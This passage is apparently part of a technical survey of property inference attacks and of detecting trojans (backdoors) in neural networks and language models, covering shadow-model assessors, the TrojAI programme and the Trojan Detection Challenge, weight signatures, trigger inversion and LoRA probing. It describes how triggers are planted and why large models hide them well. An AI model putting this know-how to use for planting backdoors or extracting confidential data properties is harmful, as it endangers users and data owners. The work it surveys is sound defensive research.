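A conference paper by Ganju and colleagues from the same year reports the best-known results. The assessor learned from 800 shadow models per group, all trained to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was 97% accurate at distinguishing networks whose training data was 38% women from those whose data was 65% women. It was 100% accurate at distinguishing networks whose training data included no white people from those whose data was 87% white people.

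Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, closely reproduced both figures, then repeated the tests with stricter controls. They gave the builder and the network's owner separate records, made all the datasets the same size, and kept the proportion of high earners constant. In the test on the share of women, accuracy fell from 97% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the original assessor had mostly detected other differences between the datasets. Accuracy in the test on race remained high, at 99.9%, but that test compares two extremes.

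Another of their experiments shows that shared data can be misleading. The networks learned to find hijacked computers in records of internet traffic, and the assessor had to predict how tightly clustered the connections in the training data were. When the shadow models and the assessed networks drew on the same pool of data, ten shadow models were enough for near-perfect accuracy. With separate data, accuracy was about 51%.

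Suri and Evans also asked whether anyone needs to read the weights at all, and tried two tests that use only a network's answers:

- The loss test runs the network on a sample from each candidate population and picks the population on which it is more accurate. It needs no shadow models.
- The threshold test uses 50 shadow models per candidate to find which sample best separates the two groups by accuracy, and where to put the cut-off.

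The threshold test did as well as the assessor that read the weights on the share of women in the census data, at 62.7% against 62.1%. The threshold test reached 92.4% on race. The loss test was no better than guessing in either case.

The next table covers a wider range of shares. The third column gives the smallest difference between two shares that the best of the three methods detected with at least 75% accuracy. The last column gives R² values for assessors that Suri and Evans trained to predict the share itself from a model's weights. These values are approximate, calculated from the published errors with a constant guess of 50% as the baseline.

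| Training data | Property | Difference detected | R² for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Share of women | 50 points | 0.47 |
| Census records | Share of white people | 60 points | 0.09 |
| Photographs of celebrities | Share of women | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Photographs of celebrities | Share of old people | 60 points | 0.53 |
| X-rays of hands | Share of women | 20 points | 0.97 |

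Suri and Evans calculate how many records someone would have to draw from the training population to match such results. If two candidate shares differ by d, a person who guesses from one random record is right with probability (1 + d)/2. For a difference of 50 points that is 75%, about as accurate as the assessor trained on 800 shadow models per group is at distinguishing sex ratios in the census data. At 60 points, guessing from one record is more accurate than the assessor. For the X-rays, it would take about ten records to match the assessor.

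When the assessor predicts the share itself, the equivalent number of records is

n = α(1 − α) / ω

where α is the true share and ω is the squared error. With a share of 50% and a squared error of 0.001, n is 250, and the published average for the X-rays is 269. This measure flatters weak assessors, however. The one for race in the census data gets credit for six records, although its squared error of 0.091 is hardly better than the 0.1 that comes from always guessing 50%.

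The X-ray networks may be easy to read because they all use the same pretrained layers and differ only in a small network on top, which makes their weights easier to compare. The assessor also learned far more from the weights than from the answers in networks that classify papers in a citation graph. The weights gave it as much information about the average number of links per paper as about 40 sampled records would, while both output tests gave it less than one record's worth.

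Information about a property seems to be spread through the network. Stock and colleagues found that assessors trained to detect the same property relied on different parts of the weights, and that hardening a network against one assessor did not protect it from others.

In all these experiments, the builder has data very similar to the owner's. Berthold (2025) calls this a very strong assumption that real attackers often could not meet. The thesis, *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, extends the method from two candidate shares to as many as 20.

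### Language models trained on private conversations

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, applied shadow models to language models. They further trained existing models on conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. Some models learned to produce only the doctor's reply, and others the whole conversation. The difference matters because patients usually reveal their sex in what they say.

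The builder trained five or six shadow models for each of seven shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and had every model write about 100,000 texts from each of three openings, such as a patient greeting the doctor. The summary recorded how often each of a few dozen chosen words appeared, and boosted decision trees predicted the share of women from these frequencies. For one model that had learned whole conversations, the most informative words included "his", "her" and "female".

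Huang and colleagues compared this with simple counting, in which another language model labels the patient's sex in a few thousand generated texts. The table shows the error in percentage points, averaged over the three true shares.

| Model | Replies only, word frequencies | Replies only, counting | Whole conversation, word frequencies | Whole conversation, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
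| Pythia | 13.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Always answering 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. By that standard, counting fails completely on models that learned only the replies, and the assessor is useful for two of the three. For models that learned whole conversations, counting is slightly better than the assessor and needs no shadow models. Asking a model directly for the percentage worked about as badly as always answering 50%.

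The assessor's accuracy can also depend on whether the shadow models start from the same base model as the owner's. When Huang and colleagues trained the shadow models from Llama 3 and applied the assessor to a version of Llama 1 trained on replies, with 30% women in the data, the error rose from 6.9 to 20.2 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have given an error of 20 points. For models trained on whole conversations, the mismatch made little difference.

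A model's answers also reflect any later training. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that further training can shift a finished model's answers so that they no longer reveal what share of the original training data had a given property, while the model stays useful. An estimate based on answers therefore describes the model's current behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of its training data.

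### How serious is this leak?

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that facts about a whole dataset do much harm to individuals. To learn a person's diagnosis, an attacker would have to test whether a record with that diagnosis was in the training data, a different attack with its own difficulties. Domingo-Ferrer allows one exception in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. If one device is a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is a fact about the owner.

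Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, found that facts about a whole dataset can make attacks on individuals more effective. They inferred what proportion of the training data had a certain property, then used that proportion to balance the examples for an attack that infers a hidden attribute of a given image. On one image classifier, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 89%. A similar combination improved an attack that detects whether an image was in the training data, but only from 63% to 67%.

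This qualifies Domingo-Ferrer's argument but does not overturn it, because the fact about the individual still comes from the second attack, which requires the individual's own image.

Other researchers worry about the owner of the data. Ateniese and colleagues wrote that they were interested in trade secrets, such as which recordings make one speech recogniser better than another, and not in privacy leaks. Huang and colleagues give examples of a hospital that doesn't want to reveal how many of its patients have HIV and a company that wants to hide that most of its customers have low incomes. Differential privacy, the standard privacy safeguard, offers little protection here because it limits how much any single record can affect the model but leaves the overall proportions in the data intact.

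The leak mainly threatens organisations. The threat looks modest for ordinary classifiers, since most assessors in the stricter tests could only tell very different datasets apart. Language models that reproduce whole conversations are much more exposed, and an attacker can exploit them without an assessor.

### Finding trojans with ten queries

Detecting a trojan is harder than inferring the share of women in the training data, because the classifier's builder doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Xu and colleagues therefore train shadow models with many different trojans, a method they call jumbo learning.

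For each shadow model, the builder draws a trigger at random and adds it to some of the training examples. An input x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

and its label becomes a randomly chosen class. Here m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. Outside the mask, the input doesn't change. Inside it, α = 0 replaces the input with the pattern, while a high α leaves only a faint trace. If a pixel has a value of 0.2 and the pattern has a value of 1 there, an α of 0.9 gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

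For images, the mask covers either a square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels or the whole picture. The share of altered examples varies between 5% and 50%. The builder trains 2,048 networks with such trojans and another 2,048 without trojans.

The summary consists of answers to ten queries. Each query xⱼ is an input, and the network f responds with a confidence for each class. Joining the ten responses end to end gives

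s(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x₁₀)]

which for a task with ten classes is a list of 100 numbers. A small two-layer network g turns this list into a score for how likely the network is to contain a trojan.

Random queries are a poor choice, because a network with a trojan behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the queries X and the weights θ of the assessor together, to minimise

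Σᵢ L(g(s(fᵢ)); bᵢ) over X and θ

where bᵢ is 1 if shadow model fᵢ has a trojan and 0 if not, and L is the penalty for a wrong score. The queries start as random noise. At each step, the builder calculates how a tiny change to every pixel of every query would change the shadow models' answers, how that would change the scores, and how that would change the total penalty. Each pixel then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, as do the weights of the assessor. The shadow models themselves stay fixed.

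This calculation requires the internals of the shadow models, which the builder has. The network under inspection only has to answer ten queries. Without the tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 0.3. In the digit task, the tuned queries contain small local patterns, probably because most of the triggers in training were small.

Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text the method tunes the lists of numbers that the network's first layer converts words into. The user therefore needs access to that layer.

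### Results by task

Xu and colleagues tested the method on images, one-second voice commands, household and business electricity records, and film reviews. The trojans succeeded on 90% to almost 100% of inputs with the trigger and hardly affected accuracy on normal ones. The table gives the AUC for separating 256 networks with trojans from 256 without. "Patch" means that the trigger replaces part of the input, and "blend" means that it faintly covers all of it. The last column shows the best of four other detectors on each task.

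| Task | Trigger | Trained on many trojans | Trained on clean networks only | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Patch | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.924 |
| MNIST digits | Blend | 1.000 | 0.5 or less | 0.899 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | Patch | 0.920 | 0.640 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | Blend | 0.955 | 0.738 | 0.815 |
| Voice commands | Patch | 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| Voice commands | Blend | 0.998 | 0.859 | 0.967 |
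| Electricity records | Patch | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.565 |
| Electricity records | Blend | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Film reviews | Added words | 0.892 | 0.5 or less | 0.957 |

The assessor trained on many trojans scores 0.97 on average. Another method beats it only on film reviews, and that method needs the training data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because some of them detect suspicious inputs or training examples and had to be adapted to judge whole networks.

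The builder had only 2% of the training data, while the attacker had 50%. On CIFAR10, the clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean networks under inspection. The assessor still transferred from the shadow models to the inspected networks, so a user may be able to check a good network without being able to train one.

### Trojans unlike those in training

These test trojans came from much the same family as the training ones, although Xu and colleagues excluded exact repeats. They went on to test several kinds that the assessor had never seen:

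| What was new | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger triggers, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.967–0.999 | 0.894–0.976 |
| The trigger moves every class to the next one | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| The attacker alters a finished network | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| The trojan stays dormant until the user trains the network further | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The second row illustrates why an assessor can require fewer assumptions. Neural Cleanse, a rival detector, looks for a single class that is unusually easy to reach from all the others. If the trigger shifts every class by one, no class stands out, and Neural Cleanse has an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52.

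These results are impressive, but all the new trojans still make an image classifier give wrong answers when a visible pattern appears. The results don't show that the method would detect a completely different kind of trojan.

The shadow models can also be trained on different data from the models being tested. The AUC on MNIST stayed at 0.99 or above when the shadow models were trained on digits from another collection. On CIFAR10, training them on photographs from another collection lowered the AUC from 0.920 to 0.834 for patches and from 0.955 to 0.938 for blends.

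### Training on clean networks only

Xu and colleagues used the same ten-query design to test whether an assessor could learn what clean networks look like and flag everything else, which would make it unnecessary to invent thousands of trojans. Training fits a boundary as tightly as possible around the clean shadow models and adjusts the queries to serve that goal.

The clean-only version works very well on electricity records and reasonably well on voice commands, but does no better than guessing on film reviews and on digits with a blended trigger. Xu and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that clean networks under inspection also look unusual, because they learned from 25 times as much data as the shadow models. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two groups were almost equally accurate on film reviews. Another possibility is that training only on clean models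 doesn't steer the queries towards inputs on which trojans make a difference. A user can't tell in advance whether the clean-only version will work on a new task, so the invented trojans seem to be worth the extra work.

### Answers or weights?

The method of Xu and colleagues needs the network's confidence for every class, which some services don't provide. The loss and threshold tests of Suri and Evans need only the predicted label.

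Once the assessor is trained, it can also check networks very quickly. Preparing it for the digit task took about 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of it spent training the 4,096 shadow models. Checking a network then took 2.6 milliseconds, while the other detectors needed between 27 seconds and 12 minutes. Compared with Neural Cleanse, which took 57 seconds per network, the assessor saves time overall after about 860 networks. Xu and colleagues also got good results with only 256 shadow models, which would lower that number to about 60. An assessor that reads weights also takes a long time to prepare but little time to check each network.

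The clearest advantage of reading answers is that their number doesn't depend on the network's design. Ten queries to a ten-class network give 100 numbers whether it has four layers or 200, while the number of weights varies with the design. Xu and colleagues tested this on cat-versus-dog classifiers of six standard designs. They trained the assessor on five designs and applied it to the sixth, holding out each in turn, and the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each figure comes from only 32 networks, so the differences between designs could easily be chance, but all six are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

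The assessor works only on models trained for the same task as its shadow models. One built for digits can't check a network that classifies voice commands, because its queries would not be meaningful inputs and the network's answers would refer to different classes. Each new task requires new shadow models and new queries.

It is less clear whether weights or answers give an assessor more useful information. The weights determine every answer, so in principle they contain at least as much information, but an assessor may find them harder to interpret. Suri and Evans found that weights worked far better than answers on the X-rays and the citation graph, and about equally well on some of the census tests. But their output tests reduce each network to one or two accuracy figures, so ten tuned queries might well have narrowed the gap.

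## Classifying raw weights to find trojans

Xu and colleagues look for trojans in a network's answers to ten queries. Other researchers look for them in the weights, because planting a trojan usually requires changing the weights. A user who has downloaded a model has its weights but normally no example of the trigger. Training a classifier on weights requires many clean and trojaned networks, and a US government programme has produced much of what is publicly available.

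### TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme focuses on finished models because, according to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, organisations can't realistically check the vast public datasets and downloaded models that developers use to build new models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme as a series of competition rounds, listed in its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, from image classification in 2020 to cybersecurity in December 2024. In each round, NIST released some labelled models for building detectors and kept others secret to score the detectors.

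*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), covers 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of which have trojans. The models range from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. NIST released about 1,000 labelled models in each of the first four rounds but only 12 in the first round on large language models, in April 2024. It reduced the number partly to encourage detectors that need few examples.

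The Trojan Detection Challenge was a separate competition at NeurIPS 2022. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a detection track with 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned. The winning team reached an AUC of 0.9998. For three of the four image datasets, the team mainly used simple regressions fitted to simple statistics of each layer's weights.

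The organisers also ran the ten-query method of Xu and colleagues, which reached only 0.634. The organisers had made the trojans harder to detect than usual, and the 250 labelled networks per dataset were far fewer than the 4,096 that Xu and colleagues trained for each task. The result still suggests that weights can contain clear traces of a trojan that don't show up in a network's answers to ten queries.

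### A signature in the final layer

One such trace is simple enough to find without training an assessor. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found it in the last layer of image classifiers. This layer has one list of weights Wᵢ for each class i, which it multiplies by the preceding activations z to get the score for that class. Each training example changes the list slightly:

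Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if class i is the example's label and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the network's confidence in class i. The example therefore adds a positive multiple of z to the list for its class and subtracts a multiple of z from every other list.

In most image classifiers, z has no negative values because the previous layer replaces them with zero. To plant a trojan, an attacker typically adds the trigger to pictures from every class and labels them all with one target class. The target's list then accumulates positive contributions from pictures of all classes, while every other list gets them only from its own class. The target's average weight should therefore be unusually high.

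Fields and colleagues test for this with a standard statistic for finding one outlier in a small sample:

Q = (highest average − second-highest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

Suppose a network has eight classes whose average weights range from −0.03 to 0.05, with the second-highest at 0.01. Q is then 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. The standard cut-off for eight values is 0.468 at 90% confidence, so the test flags this network, and the class with the highest average is the likely target.

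The evaluation used 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI models. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole picture were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the paper's table of thresholds gives a miss rate of 16% for these models, although its text gives 2%.

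The test needs no example models, but Reese and colleagues note that the normal spread of final-layer weights differs between designs and datasets. A builder with a labelled collection of models can use it to set a better cut-off. The test then becomes a very small assessor that summarizes each model with one number.

The signature doesn't appear in every trojaned model. The argument for it assumes that the trigger works on every class, but many TrojAI triggers work on only one. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports no clear shift in models that check code for defects, even when training changed only the final layer. The trojans in these models worked more than 60% of the time.

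*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) shows that in some image classifiers the target class stands out in ways that a test for high averages could miss, such as an unusually large bias or a long tail of low weights. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for traces in the early layers instead, but finds no clear sign of one of the attacks it tests. A trained assessor has an advantage because its builder doesn't have to know in advance where the trace will be.

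### Linear classification, step by step

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) first tests the idea that a trojaned network might need larger weights, because a small trigger has to change its answer. Huster, Lin and colleagues measured the size of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's filters) by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. On models from round 11, the average norm separated clean from trojaned networks no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.5, but a random forest that received every tensor's norm separately reached 0.64. The norms therefore carry some information about trojans, but not simply through a higher average.

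They then asked whether a linear rule could separate the two groups using the weights themselves. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write out each model's weights as one long list, always in the same order. The models must share a design so that the lists match.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model. In most rounds, NIST had fine-tuned (further trained) all models of one design from the same public model, which serves as the reference.
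3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a separate classifier to each tensor, test it on training models set aside for this purpose, and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUC.
5. Score every weight in those tensors and keep the best 1,000.
6. Fit a logistic regression to these 1,000 numbers.

Subtracting the reference makes a difference in combination with the third step. By itself, it shifts all models equally, which can't make them easier to separate with a linear rule. Suppose fine-tuning changes four weights by 0.02, 0, −0.04 and 0.02. The standard deviation of these changes is about 0.024, and dividing by it gives 0.82, 0, −1.63 and 0.82. A second model that changed in the same pattern but half as much would give the same four numbers. The classifier can therefore compare the pattern of the changes even if one model trained for longer than another.

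The fourth step comes before the fifth because the tensors differ enormously in size. One layer may have 64 weights and another 20 million, and the larger one would supply most of the top 1,000 simply because it has more weights. With ten clean and ten trojaned models, about 200 of 20 million irrelevant weights would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Testing whole tensors on models set aside for the purpose removes many of these irrelevant weights.

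The score for weight k in the fifth step is

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

where AUCₖ measures how well that weight alone separates the training models. An AUC of 0.9 and an AUC of 0.1 both give a score of 0.4, because a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.

The logistic regression turns the 1,000 selected numbers xᵢ of model i into a probability pᵢ that the model is trojaned:

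pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + b))

Fitting it means choosing the coefficients w and the constant b to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. A penalty keeps the coefficients small. Its strength is the only setting that the builder tunes, using 30 rounds of cross-validation in which a tenth of the models are left out each time.

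### Results on the TrojAI rounds

The table shows the AUC on NIST's secret test models. The last column gives the best competing entry on the public leaderboard at the time.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Designs | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
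| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are very good for such a simple learner, especially since Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while competitors usually tailored theirs to each one. The results were weaker in round 13, where the test models and their triggers differed from those in the training set.

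Huster and colleagues also left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 on round 15. It didn't change on the two reinforcement learning rounds, whose models began from random weights and so had no common reference. Without tensor selection, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on round 15 and from 0.89 to 0.82 on round 16.

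The number of training models matters more than any single step. Round 9 had 210 labelled language models, but each of the nine combinations of task and design needed its own classifier. That left about 23 models per classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the test models that NIST had since released, every classifier reached at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. They conclude that the method generally needs about 50 training models, although a few designs need far fewer.

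### What sorting gains and loses

The linear classifier treats each position in the list as a separate quantity, so it has trouble with networks whose hidden units come in an arbitrary order. Huster and colleagues sorted the values within each tensor to address this.

They compared the two versions on the 2022 challenge, whose networks they describe as starting from random weights, and on the fine-tuned networks of round 11:

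| Source | Design and data | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | Residual network, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | Residual network, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
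| Round 11 | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps the first group because it removes differences that have nothing to do with trojans. It hurts the second group because fine-tuned copies of one model keep their units in the same order, and sorting destroys the useful information in each weight's position. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along different dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the models' units, but none of these reliably beat plain sorting.

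They confirmed the benefit of sorting on 400 networks that they trained from random starts on pictures of clothing. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for the classifier to reach an AUC above 0.95. Without it, the classifier did poorly, especially on convolutional networks.

Sorting isn't always necessary for models trained from random starts, however. On the two reinforcement learning rounds, the unsorted version did as well as the sorted one or slightly better. How much sorting hurts detection on fine-tuned models also varies. On the leaderboard, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 on round 15 but left it at 0.99 on round 11, which is hard to reconcile with the losses in the table. A builder with enough labelled models can try both versions.

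Mazeika and colleagues made the trojaned 2022 networks by further training clean ones. An assessor might therefore partly detect the extra training rather than the trojan itself.

### Statistics and symmetry-respecting networks

Other TrojAI teams summarised the weights before classifying them. The International Computer Science Institute computed statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer, and gave them to standard tree-based learners. The statistics included averages, extremes, singular values and stable rank. The stable rank of a weight matrix A is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared largest singular value, ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂², which is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix has a strong effect.

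According to Reese and colleagues, this detector reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 on five of seven rounds. It did better than the linear classifier on round 16 (0.95 against 0.89) and on the difficult round 13 (0.75 against 0.52). Checking all the models took 9 to 50 minutes on most rounds. Round 13 took 34 hours because the team computed many more features.

The research institute SRI International built networks that respect the symmetry exactly. The team began by working out what an order-independent function can look like. A general function of three numbers, written out as far as squares and products, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single numbers and nine for their products. If the order must not matter, many of these have to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

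a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

The same reasoning applies to a weight matrix whose rows and columns can each be reordered. SRI's network multiplies copies of the matrix together, sums over rows or columns, and passes the results through ordinary learned layers.

This approach rarely led the rankings. In round 12, where the models detect malicious PDF files, SRI's network scored 0.80 using raw weights and 0.67 using histograms of weights and eigenvalues. The statistics-based detector scored 0.99 on the same round. The raw-weight version also needed too much memory for larger models. SRI's team suggests that the network lost too much information by ignoring the order of the layers as well as the order of the units. That is plausible, since the order of the layers is not arbitrary, and the unsorted linear classifier does well on fine-tuned models because it uses position.

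### Reconstructing the trigger instead

The main alternative in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. In its basic form, an investigator chooses a target class and repeatedly adjusts a pattern on some clean inputs until the network assigns them to that class. If a small pattern works on many inputs, it may be the trigger. Since the target is unknown, the search has to cover many classes.

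The approaches overlap somewhat. SRI's TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers for each network and describes their shape, colour and effect as numbers. A trained classifier then assesses the network from these numbers.

The table compares the best AUC of the two weight-based detectors, linear and statistical, with that of the best inversion method, for rounds where Reese and colleagues report both.

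| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 17 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The table leaves out the reinforcement learning rounds. Reese and colleagues list inversion scores of 1.00 for those rounds, but the method they describe for these models doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

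Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis suits fine-tuned models, where a detector can examine what changed from a known starting point, and that inversion works better on models trained from scratch. Inversion scored at least 0.90 on each of the first four image rounds, where most models probably started from random weights. The reinforcement learning rounds are an exception, because weight analysis worked well on them even though the models started from random weights.

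Weight analysis, like the ten-query method, requires most of its work at the start. Inversion can work with few or no example models, but it requires a long search for each model checked. It also relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

For an investigator, the biggest difference between the two methods is the evidence they produce. A weight-based assessor gives only a probability, without showing what the trigger looks like or what it makes the model do, so it would be hard to contradict a supplier who denies planting a trojan. Inversion produces a candidate trigger that anyone can add to fresh inputs to see whether the model misbehaves.

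This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a reconstructed pattern can prove that a model has a weakness but not that someone put it there. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and some of these work much like triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and report that they often caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues suggest screening many models by their weights and then using inversion on the suspicious ones. This is sensible for fine-tuned models, provided the screening rarely misses a trojan.

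### Why larger models are harder

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis becomes less accurate as models grow. They attribute this to spare capacity. A small network has little of it, so a trojan requires large changes to individual weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Spare capacity depends on size relative to the task, so a large network with a simple task has the most. They consider inversion arguably the more successful approach in the programme, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

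In one comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models became larger. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result, because larger models also have more features, which require more training examples, and some designs may show trojans more clearly than others. Later TrojAI rounds also supplied fewer labelled models, so the programme's overall trend could reflect model size, the shortage of examples, or both. In Round 9's question-answering task, the linear classifier also did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the more complex RoBERTa, but this result has similar limits.

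Trojans can be hard to detect from weights even in small models. *Weight Oracles* (2026) tests a language model that reads the weights of tiny transformers, each with about 2,000 weights excluding word embeddings. In one setting, the language model's AUC ranged from 0.97 for one type of trojan to 0.50, or chance, for another.

If spare capacity is the main problem, developers could make trojans easier to find by using networks no larger than the task requires. Huster and colleagues propose this as a defence but have not tested it.

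## Assessing large pre-trained models

Assessors for small networks learn from hundreds or thousands of examples, but nobody can train thousands of large language models for this purpose.

A model's size also makes simple summary statistics less useful. Suppose the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.05, and further training moves each of them by about 0.001 in a random direction. The standard deviation rises only to √(0.05² + 0.001²), or 0.05001, even though those small movements contain everything the layer has newly learned.

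Researchers avoid both problems by assessing fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fine-tuning takes far less work than the original training, so they can produce thousands of versions and give the assessor only the differences between each version and the base.

### Why a shared base model helps

In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) call a base model and the models fine-tuned from it a "model tree". They analysed about 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose origins are recorded. Twenty trees contain half of these models, so an assessor that works only within one tree can still be useful.

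An experiment on the effect of a shared origin used two populations of 500 small residual networks. Each network learned 25 image classes drawn at random from the same 50. The networks in one population all started from a single network that had been trained for one round on other classes, while each network in the other population started from its own random weights. A linear assessor then predicted from the weights which classes each network had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for networks with a shared start and 50.2% for the others, which is no better than guessing.

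Networks that start from the same weights largely avoid the problem of permutation symmetry. Adding networks from the same tree to the training set improved the assessor, but adding networks from other trees made it worse. Accuracy on one tree fell from 84.4% with 350 of its own networks to 72.4% after the researchers added 1,050 networks from three other trees.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves a layer's weights W as they are and learns a matrix to add to them:

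ΔW = BA

If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, so the adapter stores 16,000 numbers. Developers often share adapters as separate files, so an assessor can get the difference from the base model directly.

Adapters have their own symmetry, because different matrices B and A can produce the same update ΔW. For example, if a rank-1 adapter has a column B containing 2 and 4 and a row A containing 3 and 1, their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Halving B and doubling A changes the stored numbers but not the product. In general, replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves ΔW unchanged, so infinitely many files describe the same adapter.

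Multiplying B by A removes the ambiguity but produces a large matrix. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, use the singular value decomposition instead:

ΔW = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a strength σₖ. The example has one term, with a strength of √200, or about 14.1, whichever version of the file you start from. The method computes the terms from B and A without writing out ΔW. In one test, this took 0.8 milliseconds instead of 73. A transformer then reads the terms from all layers and makes the prediction.

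### Probing a single layer

Even within one tree, a linear assessor that takes every weight in a layer as input is very large. It needs 59 million coefficients to answer 100 yes-or-no questions from a layer with about 590,000 weights. ProbeX, the method of Horwitz and colleagues, needs 2.3 million.

Let X be the layer's weight matrix, with one row per output unit and one column per input. For an adapter, X is the product BA. The assessor has a learned matrix U, each column of which is an artificial input to the layer. Multiplying the two gives the response

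S = XU

in which each column shows how the layer's units react to one of these inputs. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns the response into a prediction:

prediction = T Σₖ Mₖ max(0, Vᵀ X uₖ)

Here uₖ is column k of U. The matrix V compresses every response in the same way, Mₖ processes the compressed response to uₖ, and T turns the total into one score per class. Training adjusts all these matrices together. Xu and colleagues similarly tune their ten queries along with their assessor, but their queries pass through the whole network, while the columns of U pass through one layer. Horwitz and colleagues call these columns "probes", but unlike input probes, these columns help to judge a whole model.

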